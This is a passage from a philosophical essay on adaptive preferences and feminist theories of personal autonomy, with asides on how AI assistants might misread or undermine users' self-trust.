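where v is the value of an option to the person, after subtracting any punishment, and e is about 2.718.

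If the women can choose only between home work and idleness, all three choose home work about 98% of the time. When paid work is also available, A chooses it about 98% of the time. B and C choose it about 5% of the time, because e³ ÷ (e³ + e⁶ + e²) is roughly 20 ÷ 431.

| | Home work or idleness | Paid work also on offer | Paid work on offer, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% home work | 98% paid work | 98% paid work |
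| B | 98% home work | 5% paid work | 5% paid work |
| C | 98% home work | 5% paid work | 98% paid work |

B and C match exactly in the first two situations because the rule depends only on an option's overall value. A woman who valued paid work at 6 and expected a punishment worth 3 would match them too. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because watching B and C for a thousand days would give a precise estimate of the 5% without revealing the reason for it.

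The reason matters because B and C need different things. C needs protection from her family, and a course on the rewards of paid work would be useless to her and probably insulting. If officials protected B from a punishment nobody was threatening, she would keep working at home, and they might wrongly conclude that women in general don't want jobs.

Removing the punishment would make the two women behave differently, provided that C believes it has gone. Weakening it can be enough. If it fell from 7 points to 3, C would take paid work about 73% of the time, so an observer might learn something from what she does when her family is away. B might also change, because she would still try paid work about one time in twenty and might find that she likes it. If she then worked more, an observer who had not seen the change could mistake her for C.

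A fourth woman, D, has never cared for paid work and has always valued it at 3, even though she grew up with plenty of chances to do it. She chooses exactly as B does in all three situations. Only their pasts differ, so to tell them apart an observer would need to know what B wanted before her options narrowed, or what she would have wanted if they had been wider.

In *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, Brian Hill (2007) treats this as a problem in the logic of preference change, and finds that existing theories don't account firmly for adaptive preferences. The difficulty, according to Hill, is relating decisions that someone makes in different situations. The table has the same difficulty. To compare C's choices before and after the punishment ends, we have to assume that her values stayed the same. If we allow them to change whenever her situation does, we can explain any pattern of choices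 equally well with or without adaptation.

An AI system that learns people's values from their choices can't distinguish B from C without other evidence, such as what the women say, what they chose in the past, or what they do when the penalties change. For example, an assistant that recommends jobs may stop showing them to both women because they almost never apply. From then on it would record only their choices between home work and idleness, and even A's choices between those two would look the same as theirs.

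### Do people come to like what they expect?

The example assumes that B's values changed. Psychologists have studied whether expectations change what people want. Surveys had long shown that people tend to rate the events they want as likely, but this could be because wanting an event makes people think it likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, therefore changed people's expectations and measured the effect on their wishes.

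In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, 288 people in California completed one of five versions of a survey. Each version attributed a different forecast to the same group of experts, ranging from an eight-point win for Al Gore (51% to 43%) to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. Republicans rated each candidate higher when the forecast favoured him. Democrats did the same for Gore, but the rise in their ratings of Bush was small enough that it could have been chance. Among people who supported neither party, the forecast made no reliable difference.

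Kay and colleagues then told 203 Stanford students that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing over the next three years. Some read about a very large rise or cut, and others about a small one. The students found a large cut less desirable when it was unlikely, which resembles the fox's attitude to the grapes. They also minded a large rise less when it was likely. The odds of a small change had no such effect, presumably because the students didn't care enough about it.

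These experiments support the idea that people adjust their wishes to their prospects, at least for things that matter to them. But the students still rated cuts as more desirable than rises, whatever the odds. B's adaptation is much larger, because it moved paid work from the top of her ranking to below home work. A questionnaire that takes a few minutes can't show whether years of low expectations would have that effect.

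People can also react in the opposite way. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. Students who read that the new limits would definitely come into force viewed them more favourably than a comparison group. Students who read that the limits still needed a vote, which would probably pass, viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from the students who drove often. A second experiment, with 258 Americans, used a ban on phone use while driving. People who thought the ban was certain cared less about being able to use their phones, and people who thought it might still fail cared more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

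Laurin and colleagues' results don't fully agree with the earlier ones. None of the outcomes in the 2002 experiments was certain, yet people liked them more as they became more likely. The results may differ because an election result doesn't feel like someone taking away a freedom, though a large rise in fees comes closer to that.

Field evidence also suggests that certainty matters. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, in which people made more excuses for a change once it took effect. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency.

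If these findings carry over to families, then B and C may be the same woman at different times. C wants a job and fears the punishment, but if the threat lasts for years and she comes to see it as permanent, she may gradually stop wanting the job. The findings also complicate the obvious way to test her, because if an adviser told her that her family might relent, she could want the job more than she would if she were simply free to take it.

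### Do people get used to being poor?

Researchers have looked for adaptation over longer periods in panel data, which record the same people's answers to the same questions year after year. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied with their lives when they fell into poverty, and the deeper the poverty, the larger the drop. Clark and colleagues found little sign that satisfaction recovered while people were still poor, as it should have if they had adapted. According to a news report that quotes d'Ambrosio, *If you become poor can you ever be happy again?* (2014), falling to half the poverty line has about the same effect as separating from a partner.

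Ten years of answers to the British Household Panel Survey allow a related comparison between people who now have the same income but reached it in different ways. Over the longer run, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied with their finances than those whose incomes had held steady, but people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than the steady group. People seem to get used to having more money more readily than to having less.

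This counts against the view that people quickly adapt to hardship. But it doesn't refute Sen, whose main concern was people who have been deprived all their lives. A panel can show what happens when someone becomes poor, because it records how she felt before, but someone who has always been poor has no better period to compare with. Satisfaction also differs from preference, since B could be miserable at home and still not want a job.

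Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?*, come closer to measuring what people aspire to. They asked people how much income, education and health someone needs to get by or to live well. People with higher incomes thought more income was necessary, and so did people whose neighbours earned more. Better-educated people thought more education was necessary. We would expect both patterns if the poor had lowered their standards. But people surrounded by illness thought more health was necessary to get by, whereas we would expect them to think less was necessary if they had adapted.

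The results for income and education have other explanations too. People who think schooling is essential may therefore stay in school longer, and people in richer areas may face higher prices. David Clark (2009), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, adds that adaptation would be a serious problem for the capability approach as well as for theories based on satisfaction. If poor people's hopes have shrunk, their answers about which capabilities matter can't serve as independent support for a list of capabilities.

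### When disabled people say their lives are good

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and many other people don't believe them. The doubters can appeal to adaptation and argue that a woman who can't walk will of course say she is content, because she has had to get used to it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this way of thinking. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she argues that disability is in no way a "sub-optimal" feature of a person, though she accepts that having a disability can be a harm in a restricted sense. Some people think it is common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled. Barnes replies, in a passage quoted in Marsh's *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (2019), that most people in the 1950s probably thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight.

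Her comparison exposes a weakness in the doubters' argument. They start from the belief that disability is bad, then take a disabled woman's unhappiness as confirmation and attribute her happiness to adaptation, so nothing she says could change their minds. They also rarely apply the argument to themselves. Someone who has always been able to walk has got used to walking, and this may be part of why she can't imagine living well without it. People who became disabled as adults ought to be good witnesses because they have experienced both conditions, but a doubter can dismiss them too, on the grounds that they have had to adapt.

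The German findings give some reason to believe disabled people's reports. If people came to feel content with anything that lasted long enough, those who stayed poor should have recovered their satisfaction, and they largely didn't. So when people report being happy with a lasting condition, it may be compatible with a good life. This isn't proof, because people might adapt to some bad things and not others.

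*Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) argues that routinely mistrusting people whom others already ignore is itself an injustice. But people also say they are satisfied after mistreatment, so anyone who always takes them at their word may fail to notice that they have been wronged. Part of this conflict goes away if what people are owed doesn't depend on whether they are unhappy. A city can owe a wheelchair user a ramp into the library even if she is right that her life is going well.

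### How often would a detector be right?

Suppose a company builds a detector to help its AI assistant notice requests that rest on adapted preferences. The detector catches 80% of these requests and wrongly flags 10% of all others. If 50 out of every 1,000 requests rest on adapted preferences, the detector flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged requests, or about 30%, therefore rest on adapted preferences.

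The detector does badly because adapted preferences lie behind only 50 of the 1,000 requests, so false alarms on even a small share of the other 950 outnumber the correct flags. The company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 4% for half of the flags to be correct. If adapted preferences lay behind 300 of the requests, about 77% of the original detector's flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

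The company would also struggle to measure its detector's accuracy. It would need a set of correctly sorted requests, and the people sorting them would face the same problem as the kiln owner. They would see a woman asking for help to turn down a job, without knowing whether she was more like B, C or D. They might judge a request by whether they could imagine making it themselves. A detector trained on their judgements would tend to flag people whose lives were unfamiliar to the sorters, such as a Pirzadi woman shopping for a burqa or a deaf man who doesn't want an implant.

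The harm from the 95 false alarms depends on how the assistant responds to a flag. If it asks one tactful question, most of those users will lose a few seconds. If it refuses to help or starts to argue, it treats 95 people as dupes to reach 40 others. A question could also reveal what the choices in the table don't show, since C can say she is afraid of her family, as long as they don't read her messages.

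## Is reflective endorsement enough, whatever is endorsed?

Suppose a woman doesn't take a paid job because she believes that a wife belongs at home. She has thought about it for years and isn't afraid of anybody. A procedural theorist would take this as strong evidence that the preference is her own. The theorist might think her belief is false, or suspect that she learned it from people who benefit from it, but neither would by itself show that the preference isn't hers.

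The philosopher Marilyn Friedman defends this position with a harder example, a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious convictions about marriage. Friedman holds that people are autonomous when they act on wants or values they have reflected on and endorsed. If the woman really cares about these convictions, her decision to stay is autonomous, even if she reached it partly by adjusting to a lack of other options.

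Friedman doesn't demand much reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it need not be conscious or deliberate, and she counts emotion and imagination as ways of attending to what one values. In a review of Friedman's 2003 book *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics*, Mackenzie quotes her as saying that "practically any self-reflective reaffirmation will do". Friedman sets the threshold low because she sees value in people living by the wants and concerns that matter most to them.

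She does require that the reflection be free of coercion and manipulation, and a violent husband makes that difficult. She accepts that many abusive relationships are too controlling to allow autonomy, and that choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what someone cares about. But she thinks people can still act on their deeper concerns under such conditions. Her example is most convincing if we imagine a woman whose faith would keep her in the marriage even if she had money and somewhere safe to go.

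The woman may realise that staying puts her future autonomy at risk. Friedman replies that autonomy is only one of several values, and that the woman may rank others above it. A man who takes a monastic vow of obedience does something similar, and few people would say that the vow can't be his own. Friedman still regards the woman who stays as less autonomous than one who rejects "autonomy-devaluing norms".

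### Would she disown it, and would she answer for it?

The philosopher John Christman offers a test for any desire. If a person reflected critically on how she came to have the desire and would then judge it to be bad, or react to it with a negative emotion, she is alienated from it and it isn't authentically hers. If she wouldn't, and she is competent to reflect, she is autonomous with respect to it. Frankfurt would count the desire to run as the hypnotized man's own as long as he identifies with it, whereas Christman would ask how the man would feel about running once he knew about the hypnotist.

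Andrea Westlund, another American philosopher, looks at how a person responds to criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to consider and respond to what critics say, even though their arguments don't convince her. The other isn't. Westlund thinks only the first is autonomous.

In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) explains that the answerability she requires for autonomy is different from debating skill. An answerable person feels that she owes a response to legitimate questions, and accepts that she might be unable to defend some of her values. A deeply deferential wife may be able to construct an argument for her way of life, but she feels no obligation to give one, and hears any challenge to it as meant for her husband. Westlund therefore also denies autonomy to a comedy sketch character whom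 the philosopher James Rocha offers as a counterexample, a blind white supremacist who doesn't know that he is black. He has written scores of books defending his views and can argue at length, but he can't entertain the possibility that he is wrong.

Real women also defend positions like the one Westlund describes. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* (2018) applies Westlund's and Oshana's theories to members of the Women's Mosque Movement in Egypt, who argue for their non-liberal religious values and work hard to live by them.

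Westlund says that her account is content-neutral, because an answerable person may hold any values. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, objects that holding yourself answerable means applying a standard to yourself, and that people disagree about when they owe anyone an explanation. Westlund replies that a person can meet the standard without believing in it, just as someone can reflectively endorse her desires without having a theory of reflective endorsement. This seems right, but her standard is still easier to meet in a community that values discussion than in one that treats questions as insolence.

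In the same symposium, Christman wondered why the questions need to come from other people. If their purpose is to make sure that someone has thought her values through, a cleverly programmed machine could ask them. An AI assistant could now do this fairly well. But Westlund also wants the person to feel that she owes an answer, and a user might give a chatbot good answers without feeling that she owed it any.

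### Why ignore what she chose?

Many feminist philosophers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because they associated it with the self-made man who depends on nobody. That image hardly fit people who want to care for others or to rely on them. On a content-neutral theory, a mother who wants to depend on her husband while their children are small can be as autonomous as a bachelor who wants to live alone. Someone who keeps the religion she was born into can be as autonomous as someone who leaves it. Friedman adds that women's traditional lives often express values worth caring about.

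Content-neutrality also keeps self-government separate from making the right choices, so a terrible mistake can still be fully autonomous. This is probably the best reason for the view, because it follows from the meaning of self-government and doesn't depend on how the theory is used.

Friedman and Christman also appeal to respect. Christman wants autonomy to limit paternalism, so he needs a standard that most competent adults can meet. He argues that if a woman accepts subservience out of sincere religious devotion, and there is nothing wrong with her reasoning, then denying that she is autonomous amounts to silencing her. Friedman says that if the two kinds of theory are otherwise about equally convincing, we should choose the content-neutral kind. She fears that a more demanding theory would lead people to regard more of the people around them as failures and to respect fewer of them.

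Daventry (2020) answers in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that having the authority to govern yourself is different from doing it. A woman who always votes as her husband tells her has as much right to vote as anyone else. Daventry also points out that we don't usually judge theories by whether they are disrespectful. Philosophers may reject a moral theory because it condemns too many innocent acts, but they don't complain that it disrespects the people who performed them.

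Her distinction defeats the claim that a demanding theory of autonomy must justify paternalism. It doesn't fully answer Friedman, who was partly predicting how people would behave. A caseworker who reads that a client "lacks autonomy" may start making decisions for her, whatever the theorist intended. Only evidence about caseworkers could show whether Friedman is right. If she is, we have a reason to choose our words carefully, but that gives us no reason to believe that the client governs herself.

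### The student who wants the right look

In 1991 Paul Benson described an eighteen-year-old college student who excels at her work, has many friends and leads an active life. She regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", so she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She seems to have absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. Many feminists doubt that her desire for these treatments is really hers.

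She can nevertheless meet Friedman's, Christman's and Westlund's conditions for autonomy. She cares deeply about how she looks, and would say so if she thought about it. She feels bad about her body, but not about wanting to improve it, so she isn't alienated from the desire in Christman's sense. Benson argued that the norms are so deeply ingrained that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had been aware of acquiring them. And she may confidently explain to a critic why these standards apply to her.

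People have to assess a desire by some standard, and they usually use their other values. When the student wonders whether to spend Saturday at a salon, she consults her idea of what makes a woman admirable, the same idea that made her want to go. Her reflection will therefore support going even if that idea is mistaken.

Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, thinks that procedural theorists overlook such cases because they concentrate on outside pressure. To illustrate how oppression damages autonomy, Christman imagines a woman whom others have kept from any education, punished for her curiosity and trained for a single role. Nobody has done this to the student. Martin borrows a comparable example from the philosophers Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth. A man will find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father if everyone around him uses the phrase as a euphemism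 for being unemployed. Nobody is forcing him to do anything, but he has to think about his life in the terms his culture provides.

Benson's objection depends on a prediction about how the student would react, and some students would be furious to learn how companies profit from making women dislike their own faces. For them, Christman's test would give the result that Benson wants. The student's other values could also lead her to reconsider. She could notice that she doesn't judge her friends by their looks, or that the salon takes up time she would rather spend on her studies. The objection is decisive only if the student would learn all this and still see no reason to change her mind.

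### Which of the wife's desires is hers?

Friedman had raised a related problem in 1986, using the example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes to have only obedient desires. Gerald Dworkin's theory gives higher-order preferences the deciding role, so it seems to imply that she would exercise her autonomy by getting rid of her reluctance. Colburn reports that Friedman thought the wife might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to revise her wish to obey.

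The wife's wish to obey is a desire about her other desires, but it isn't clear why this should make it more her own. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. We suspect that it produced the wife's wish to obey.

The rebellious desire is not always the real one. Suppose a husband has resolved to do his share of the housework but doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes he didn't resent it. His desires have the same structure as the wife's, but most people would say that his resolution is what he really wants and his reluctance is just laziness. The structure can't explain why we treat the two differently. Upbringing may not explain it either, since his parents may have drilled fairness into him as thoroughly as hers drilled obedience into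 her. If we treat them differently because we think fairness is a better value than obedience, then we are judging the content of their desires.

Friedman's later theory handles the wife's case better than Dworkin's does. Friedman thinks feelings can be part of reflection, so she can say that the wife's reluctance reveals something the wife cares about. But someone still has to decide which of the wife's attitudes is deeper, and anyone who dislikes obedience will be tempted to choose the reluctance.

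### What the procedural theorist can reply

Friedman can say that the student is autonomous to a lesser degree. In her view, a person's degree of autonomy depends partly on how sophisticated their reflection is, which depends on their upbringing and education. This won't lower the student's standing much, since she does so well at college. Friedman also counts people as more autonomous if they reject norms that devalue autonomy. Walsh calls this higher level substantive autonomy, and the label fits because it ranks people by what they choose. Friedman's account is content-neutral only about who reaches the threshold for autonomy.

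Even that ranking can be hard to apply. Martin discusses a university student who appeared in abusive pornography and said the work had given her back her agency. She named control and independence among her reasons, so by her own account she values autonomy, although what she did looks like submission.

Another reply is that the student hasn't reflected well enough. Walsh proposes examining the conditions for autonomous choice in a person's past and future as well as her present. We might ask whether the student was able to question beauty norms when she was learning them, and whether she could give them up later. Diana Meyers, who treats autonomy as a set of skills, would ask whether the student can imagine living differently.

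Stricter requirements would disqualify more preferences like the student's, but also many that other people hold. Westlund observes that most of us have some deeply held values that nobody has ever challenged, and she doesn't think this makes them any less our own. Mackenzie finds a related tension within Friedman's account. Friedman wants a low threshold, so that almost everyone's perspective gets respect, but she also says that autonomy helps women recognise norms that harm them, which seems to take more than a minimal reaffirmation. It is also unclear when the student would have reflected enough. A theorist who keeps telling her to think again until she cancels the salon appointment has already decided what the right answer is.

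The procedural theorist can also accept that the student's desire is her own. He can still say that the norms are false, that they make her unhappy, and that an industry shouldn't profit from her shame, but he can't say that they damage her self-government. Rocha thinks this misses how badly oppression harms people, because its worst effect may be that a person's own values stop her from being autonomous. Westlund agrees that oppression can do this by making people unable to answer for themselves, and suspects that it happens more often than we would like to think. But she doesn't extend the claim to people who remain open to criticism. The chapter *Answerability* disagrees with her, arguing that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

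Accepting the verdict is the most consistent of these replies, because it neither makes the content of a preference matter again nor requires the student to keep reflecting until she agrees with her critics. It seems less plausible for the wife at the sink, since she has two conflicting desires and the theorist has to say which one she would need to act on to govern herself.

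## Does autonomy require self-worth, self-trust or a grasp of norms?

Procedural theorists ask how a person reflects, but someone can reflect well and still not trust her conclusions. Paul Benson gave an example in 1994. A woman is excitable and imaginative, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, sincerely believes, as most doctors of his time would, that her temperament is a sign of mental illness. She trusts him and medicine, so she comes to believe it too. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and no longer feels fit to make decisions.

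In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Allen (2008) compares the wife in Benson's example with the wife in the 1944 film *Gaslight*, whose husband tricks her into thinking she is losing her mind so that she won't notice he is after something valuable in the house. The wife in the film would be appalled to learn how she came to doubt herself, so Christman's test would count her as alienated from that doubt. But the husband in Benson's example isn't lying, and his wife might not object to how she came to doubt herself, because her reasons come from a science she respects. Benson thinks she can still reason but is no longer autonomous, because she has lost her sense of her own worth.

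### Seeing oneself as fit to answer

Benson holds that an autonomous person must regard herself as competent to answer for what she does. She must be able to meet the demands that she thinks others might appropriately make of her. Westlund instead requires a readiness to respond to critics. The physician's wife might be ready to respond, and even feel that she owes everyone an explanation, but believe that any explanation she gave would be another symptom.

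Allen defends a procedural view, on which a person acts freely if she would accept, on reflection, how she came to have her motive. He asks whether the wife would still accept this if someone told her that the diagnosis was wrong. Presumably she wouldn't, but the same reasoning may count too many people as unfree. A man who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken weather forecast also acts on a falsehood, and nobody thinks this makes him less free.

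Allen therefore distinguishes between using one's judgement on bad information and being unable to use it. The forecast doesn't impair the man's judgement. The diagnosis damages the wife's primary self-esteem, Allen's term for the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct, and without it she can't deliberate effectively. If she understood this, she would reject the way she came to withdraw from other people. Allen's reply works, but it concedes a good deal to Benson. They now agree that a person who has lost all confidence in herself isn't free, and disagree about whether self-worth is a separate requirement or something that reflection needs to function.

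Allen and Benson also disagree about whether autonomous people must be able to explain their decisions to others. Allen imagines Friedrich, who thinks he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich can't explain his decision to others, but he can still measure his conduct against his own ideals, and Allen thinks this is enough for autonomy. Given how Benson words his view, he might be able to agree, since Friedrich may not think that anyone is entitled to an explanation.

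The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the Deferential Wife may fail Benson's condition because oppression has diminished her sense of worth. But she could think that her interests matter less than her husband's without doubting her competence. If a friend asked why she gave up her home to follow him, she could explain what she thinks a good wife does and why she is proud to do it. The physician's wife couldn't give an explanation that she herself would believe.

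Natalie Stoljar objects more generally that people who have embraced oppressive norms often have the confidence to defend them, and may, like Benson's student, follow them to feel better about themselves. Benson's condition therefore misses people who have adapted successfully to oppression, although it does identify those whose sense of self-worth oppression has destroyed.

### Trusting one's own judgement

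The philosopher Trudy Govier argues in *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993) that autonomy requires self-trust. She discusses women who were victims of rape or incest, many of whom blamed themselves and came to doubt their own judgement. She reasons that reflection helps a person only if she is willing to rely on it, which requires a sense of her basic competence and worth that can survive other people's criticism. In a passage quoted in McLeod's *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy* (1999), Govier warns that someone else, such as a parent, a husband or a charismatic leader, may govern a person who can't rely on herself.

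McLeod describes self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity, and her examples show how easily people can lose it. In one, a woman called Janet had carefully charted her cycle in order to conceive, and knew she was pregnant. When she began to bleed, her doctor questioned whether she had ever been pregnant, and two tests were negative. Janet started to doubt her knowledge of her own body, worried that she had been hysterical, and felt guilty because she thought she had misled the doctor. An ultrasound then confirmed that she had been right.

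McLeod also discusses Anna, who miscarried at six weeks. Anna was very upset but thought that perhaps she shouldn't be, since it wasn't as if she had lost a baby. Women in her situation often hear that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise. McLeod draws on the philosopher Sue Campbell's theory that we work out what we feel partly by expressing it to people who recognise the feeling. If everyone around Anna treats the miscarriage as a minor event, she may become unsure whether her grief is warranted, or even whether it is grief. McLeod concludes that Anna distrusts her ability to understand her emotions about the miscarriage, though she may trust her understanding of her other emotions.

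People can also trust themselves too much, as Govier acknowledges, so McLeod requires that self-trust be justified most of the time. It is justified if it comes from processes that usually give people an accurate picture of their abilities and commitments. She argues that autonomy means directing one's life, and that people can't do this if they are badly wrong about what they are able to do. McLeod compares such a person to a canoeist who swerves about and crashes into rocks, and says the canoeist isn't really directing the canoe.

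One could answer that she is directing it badly, but nobody else is directing it, and people can govern themselves badly. McLeod is more persuasive about someone who never gets close to her own goals than about someone who merely overrates herself.

McLeod also recognises that a person can be right to distrust herself and be less autonomous as a result. When she was writing, most Canadian fertility clinics didn't publish their own live birth rates, and quoted national or worldwide figures instead. Doctors often couldn't say much about long-term risks. A patient was sensible to doubt that she could choose well in these conditions, and she needed better information more than encouragement.

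The Deferential Wife may well meet Govier's requirements, since she relies on her judgement that a wife should defer. She doesn't meet McLeod's, because McLeod holds that autonomous people fulfil moral responsibilities to themselves and that a life plan endorsing one's own subjection is incompatible with autonomy. On McLeod's view, the wife therefore lacks autonomy however much she trusts herself.

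### Knowing right from wrong, or knowing what people expect

Susan Wolf's condition concerns a person's grasp of morality rather than her confidence. Her example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant who raised him to share his values. JoJo endorses his desires completely, so on Frankfurt's theory his cruelty is his own. Wolf thinks he is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. On her view, a person must be able to recognise what moral reasons require but need not do it. A tyrant who knows that torture is wrong and orders it anyway therefore meets her condition.

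The condition may be a better test of responsibility than of autonomy, and Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) is about responsibility. We might not blame JoJo, because he never had a chance to learn better, and still think he acts on his own motives when he has someone tortured. Even the claim about blame is open to doubt, since *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on people's intuitions about JoJo don't seem to support Wolf.

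The same distinction applies to the Deferential Wife. Her upbringing may affect how much we should blame her for her servility, but this doesn't tell us whether she governs herself. If we do apply Wolf's test, she passes as long as she is able to see that her interests count as much as her husband's, even if she never thinks about it. We could get some evidence by asking her how she would feel if her daughter lived as she does. If she would be upset, she seems to have this ability but not to apply it to herself.

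In Benson's earlier theory, a person is normatively competent if she is aware of the norms that apply to her conduct, appreciates them, and can use them to evaluate her options. These norms come from the people and institutions in her life, such as her family, friends, workplace and neighbourhood, whereas Wolf's moral reasons are objective. The Deferential Wife knows very well what the people around her expect of a wife and judges herself by those expectations, so she is normatively competent. This is awkward for the theory, which Benson hoped would help to explain what oppression does to people.

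Benson saw part of the difficulty when he wrote that free agency can look like "a self-destructive goal" for women in a society whose norms deny them their dignity. He suggested that members of marginal groups could develop other norms through consciousness-raising, in which people meet to discuss their experiences. But a wife who has never been to such a meeting is still competent by the norms she has. To find her incompetent, a theorist has to judge her by standards from outside her community and explain why they apply to her. Wolf's theory supplies such standards, though Wolf has to defend the controversial claim that they are objective. Benson later changed his theory, partly to keep autonomy separate from responsibility.

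### Can someone with self-worth still want to serve?

Weak substantive accounts are not supposed to forbid any particular preference, and Benson's and Govier's conditions don't. Allen mentions Jesus and his followers as people who freely chose a life of servitude, and we have no reason to think they doubted their competence. Wolf's condition also concerns an ability, so someone who meets it may want anything. Only McLeod excludes a kind of life outright, which makes her 1999 theory strongly substantive in this respect.

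Benson's condition does exclude some reasons for wanting to serve. Two wives might both defer to their husbands in every detail, one because she thinks deference is a noble calling and the other because she thinks she is too foolish to decide anything for herself. Benson can say that only the second lacks autonomy. That seems right about her, but theorists have been arguing about the first wife.

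A defender of self-trust might reply that the first wife has the wrong kind of confidence. The philosopher Tanesini distinguishes a healthy form of intellectual self-trust, which she calls confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile forms, and traces each to a different kind of self-esteem. The wife's self-trust may be servile, but if the only evidence is that she wants to serve, the defender has rejected her preference because of its content. He needs independent evidence, such as her confidence collapsing whenever her husband is displeased.

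### What an assistant can notice, and what it can damage

An AI assistant would find it hard to tell whether a user lacks self-worth, self-trust or a grasp of norms. A user who begins with "this is probably a stupid question" might doubt herself or might just be polite. If she is asking whether two medicines are safe to take together, she is right not to trust her own guess. The Deferential Wife could ask without hesitation for a letter turning down a job.

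How someone reacts to disagreement may reveal more about her self-trust. Janet lost faith in a judgement based on her own careful records after her doctor questioned it. If an assistant expresses doubt without giving a new reason, and a user immediately drops a well-supported opinion, that is some evidence that she trusts herself too little, though she could also be tired of the conversation.

The assistant has more control over its own effect on her. The physician's wife lost her confidence because of a well-meaning man she had reason to trust, and many users will see an assistant the same way. Suppose a woman writes that she is furious with her husband for reading her messages, and the assistant replies that she sounds anxious and suggests breathing exercises. It would be treating her judgement about his behaviour as a problem with her nerves. Similarly, if Anna told an assistant about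 her miscarriage and it said only that early miscarriages are very common, the information would be accurate, but the assistant would be repeating the message that had confused her.

An assistant can take its users' claims seriously without agreeing with them. In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) argues that self-respecting people should expect others to take their claims seriously, whether or not the claims turn out to be valid. An assistant could have told Janet that two negative tests counted against her claim, that tests can be unreliable so early, and that an ultrasound might settle the matter. It would then have treated her charts as evidence, even if she had turned out to be wrong.

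Flattery can do harm too. Allen describes a supervisor who gets an insecure employee to do a menial job by regularly telling him that nobody else in the department can do it right. The employee may come to depend on the praise until he can no longer judge himself critically. *Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* argues that too much self-trust can undermine autonomy just as too little can, so an assistant that admires every business plan could harm its users. Allen thinks that someone who keeps pointing out a person's real faults, and implies that those faults can't be fixed, can damage her ability to evaluate herself as much as a flatterer can.

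Users who take criticism seriously may be especially vulnerable to manipulation. *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023) argues that autonomy requires openness to other people's criticism, and that this openness creates the vulnerability. Ignoring all objections would protect a user from bad ones, but it would also keep her from learning from good ones.

An assistant might also weaken self-trust without commenting on the user's judgement. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) worry that assistants will "intercept" people's initiatives by anticipating what they want and acting for them, for example by suggesting replies to emails or making dinner reservations. An assistant that had learned the Deferential Wife's habits might book her husband's favourite restaurant before she had wondered where she would like to eat. She would get what she expected, but have one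 less chance to find out whether she has a view of her own.

Schiller and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure what happens to people's confidence. Confidence could rise or fall, since someone freed from small decisions might feel more capable of making large ones. Researchers could test this by giving some people an assistant that makes their everyday choices for a few months, then taking it away and comparing their trust in their own judgement with that of a control group. They would also need to check how good both groups' decisions were, because on McLeod's view a fall in confidence would be no loss to people who had been overrating themselves.

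## Can the content of a choice or a person's circumstances rule out autonomy?

A wife who regards deference as a noble calling may reflect carefully, answer her critics and trust her own judgement. Philosophers who still deny that she governs herself do so on two grounds. Strong substantive theorists object to what she wants, or to her reasons for wanting it. Marina Oshana objects to the conditions she lives in, whatever she wants. Only the first view gives a reason to deny that a free woman who longs for a master is autonomous, since her desire is objectionable but her situation isn't.

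### Women who took chances with contraception

Natalie Stoljar made a well-known case for the strong substantive view in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000). She drew on *Taking Chances*, Kristin Luker's study of women who had abortions after unwanted pregnancies, although they could get contraceptives and knew how to use them. Luker thought the women had behaved rationally, because they had weighed the drawbacks of contraception against the risk of pregnancy and decided to take the risk.

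In *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, Lee (2022) lists some norms from Luker's interviews. Under these norms, women shouldn't have active sex lives, plan for sex or initiate it. Pregnancy is also supposed to make a woman worthier, and a woman is considered worth marrying only if she can have children, so she may have to prove her fertility to a man or his family. A woman who accepts these norms has a reason not to carry contraceptives, because carrying them would show that she had planned to have sex.

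Stoljar's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous." Stoljar calls this the feminist intuition.
2. Oppressive norms of femininity influenced these women's preference for taking the risk.
3. So the preference wasn't autonomous.
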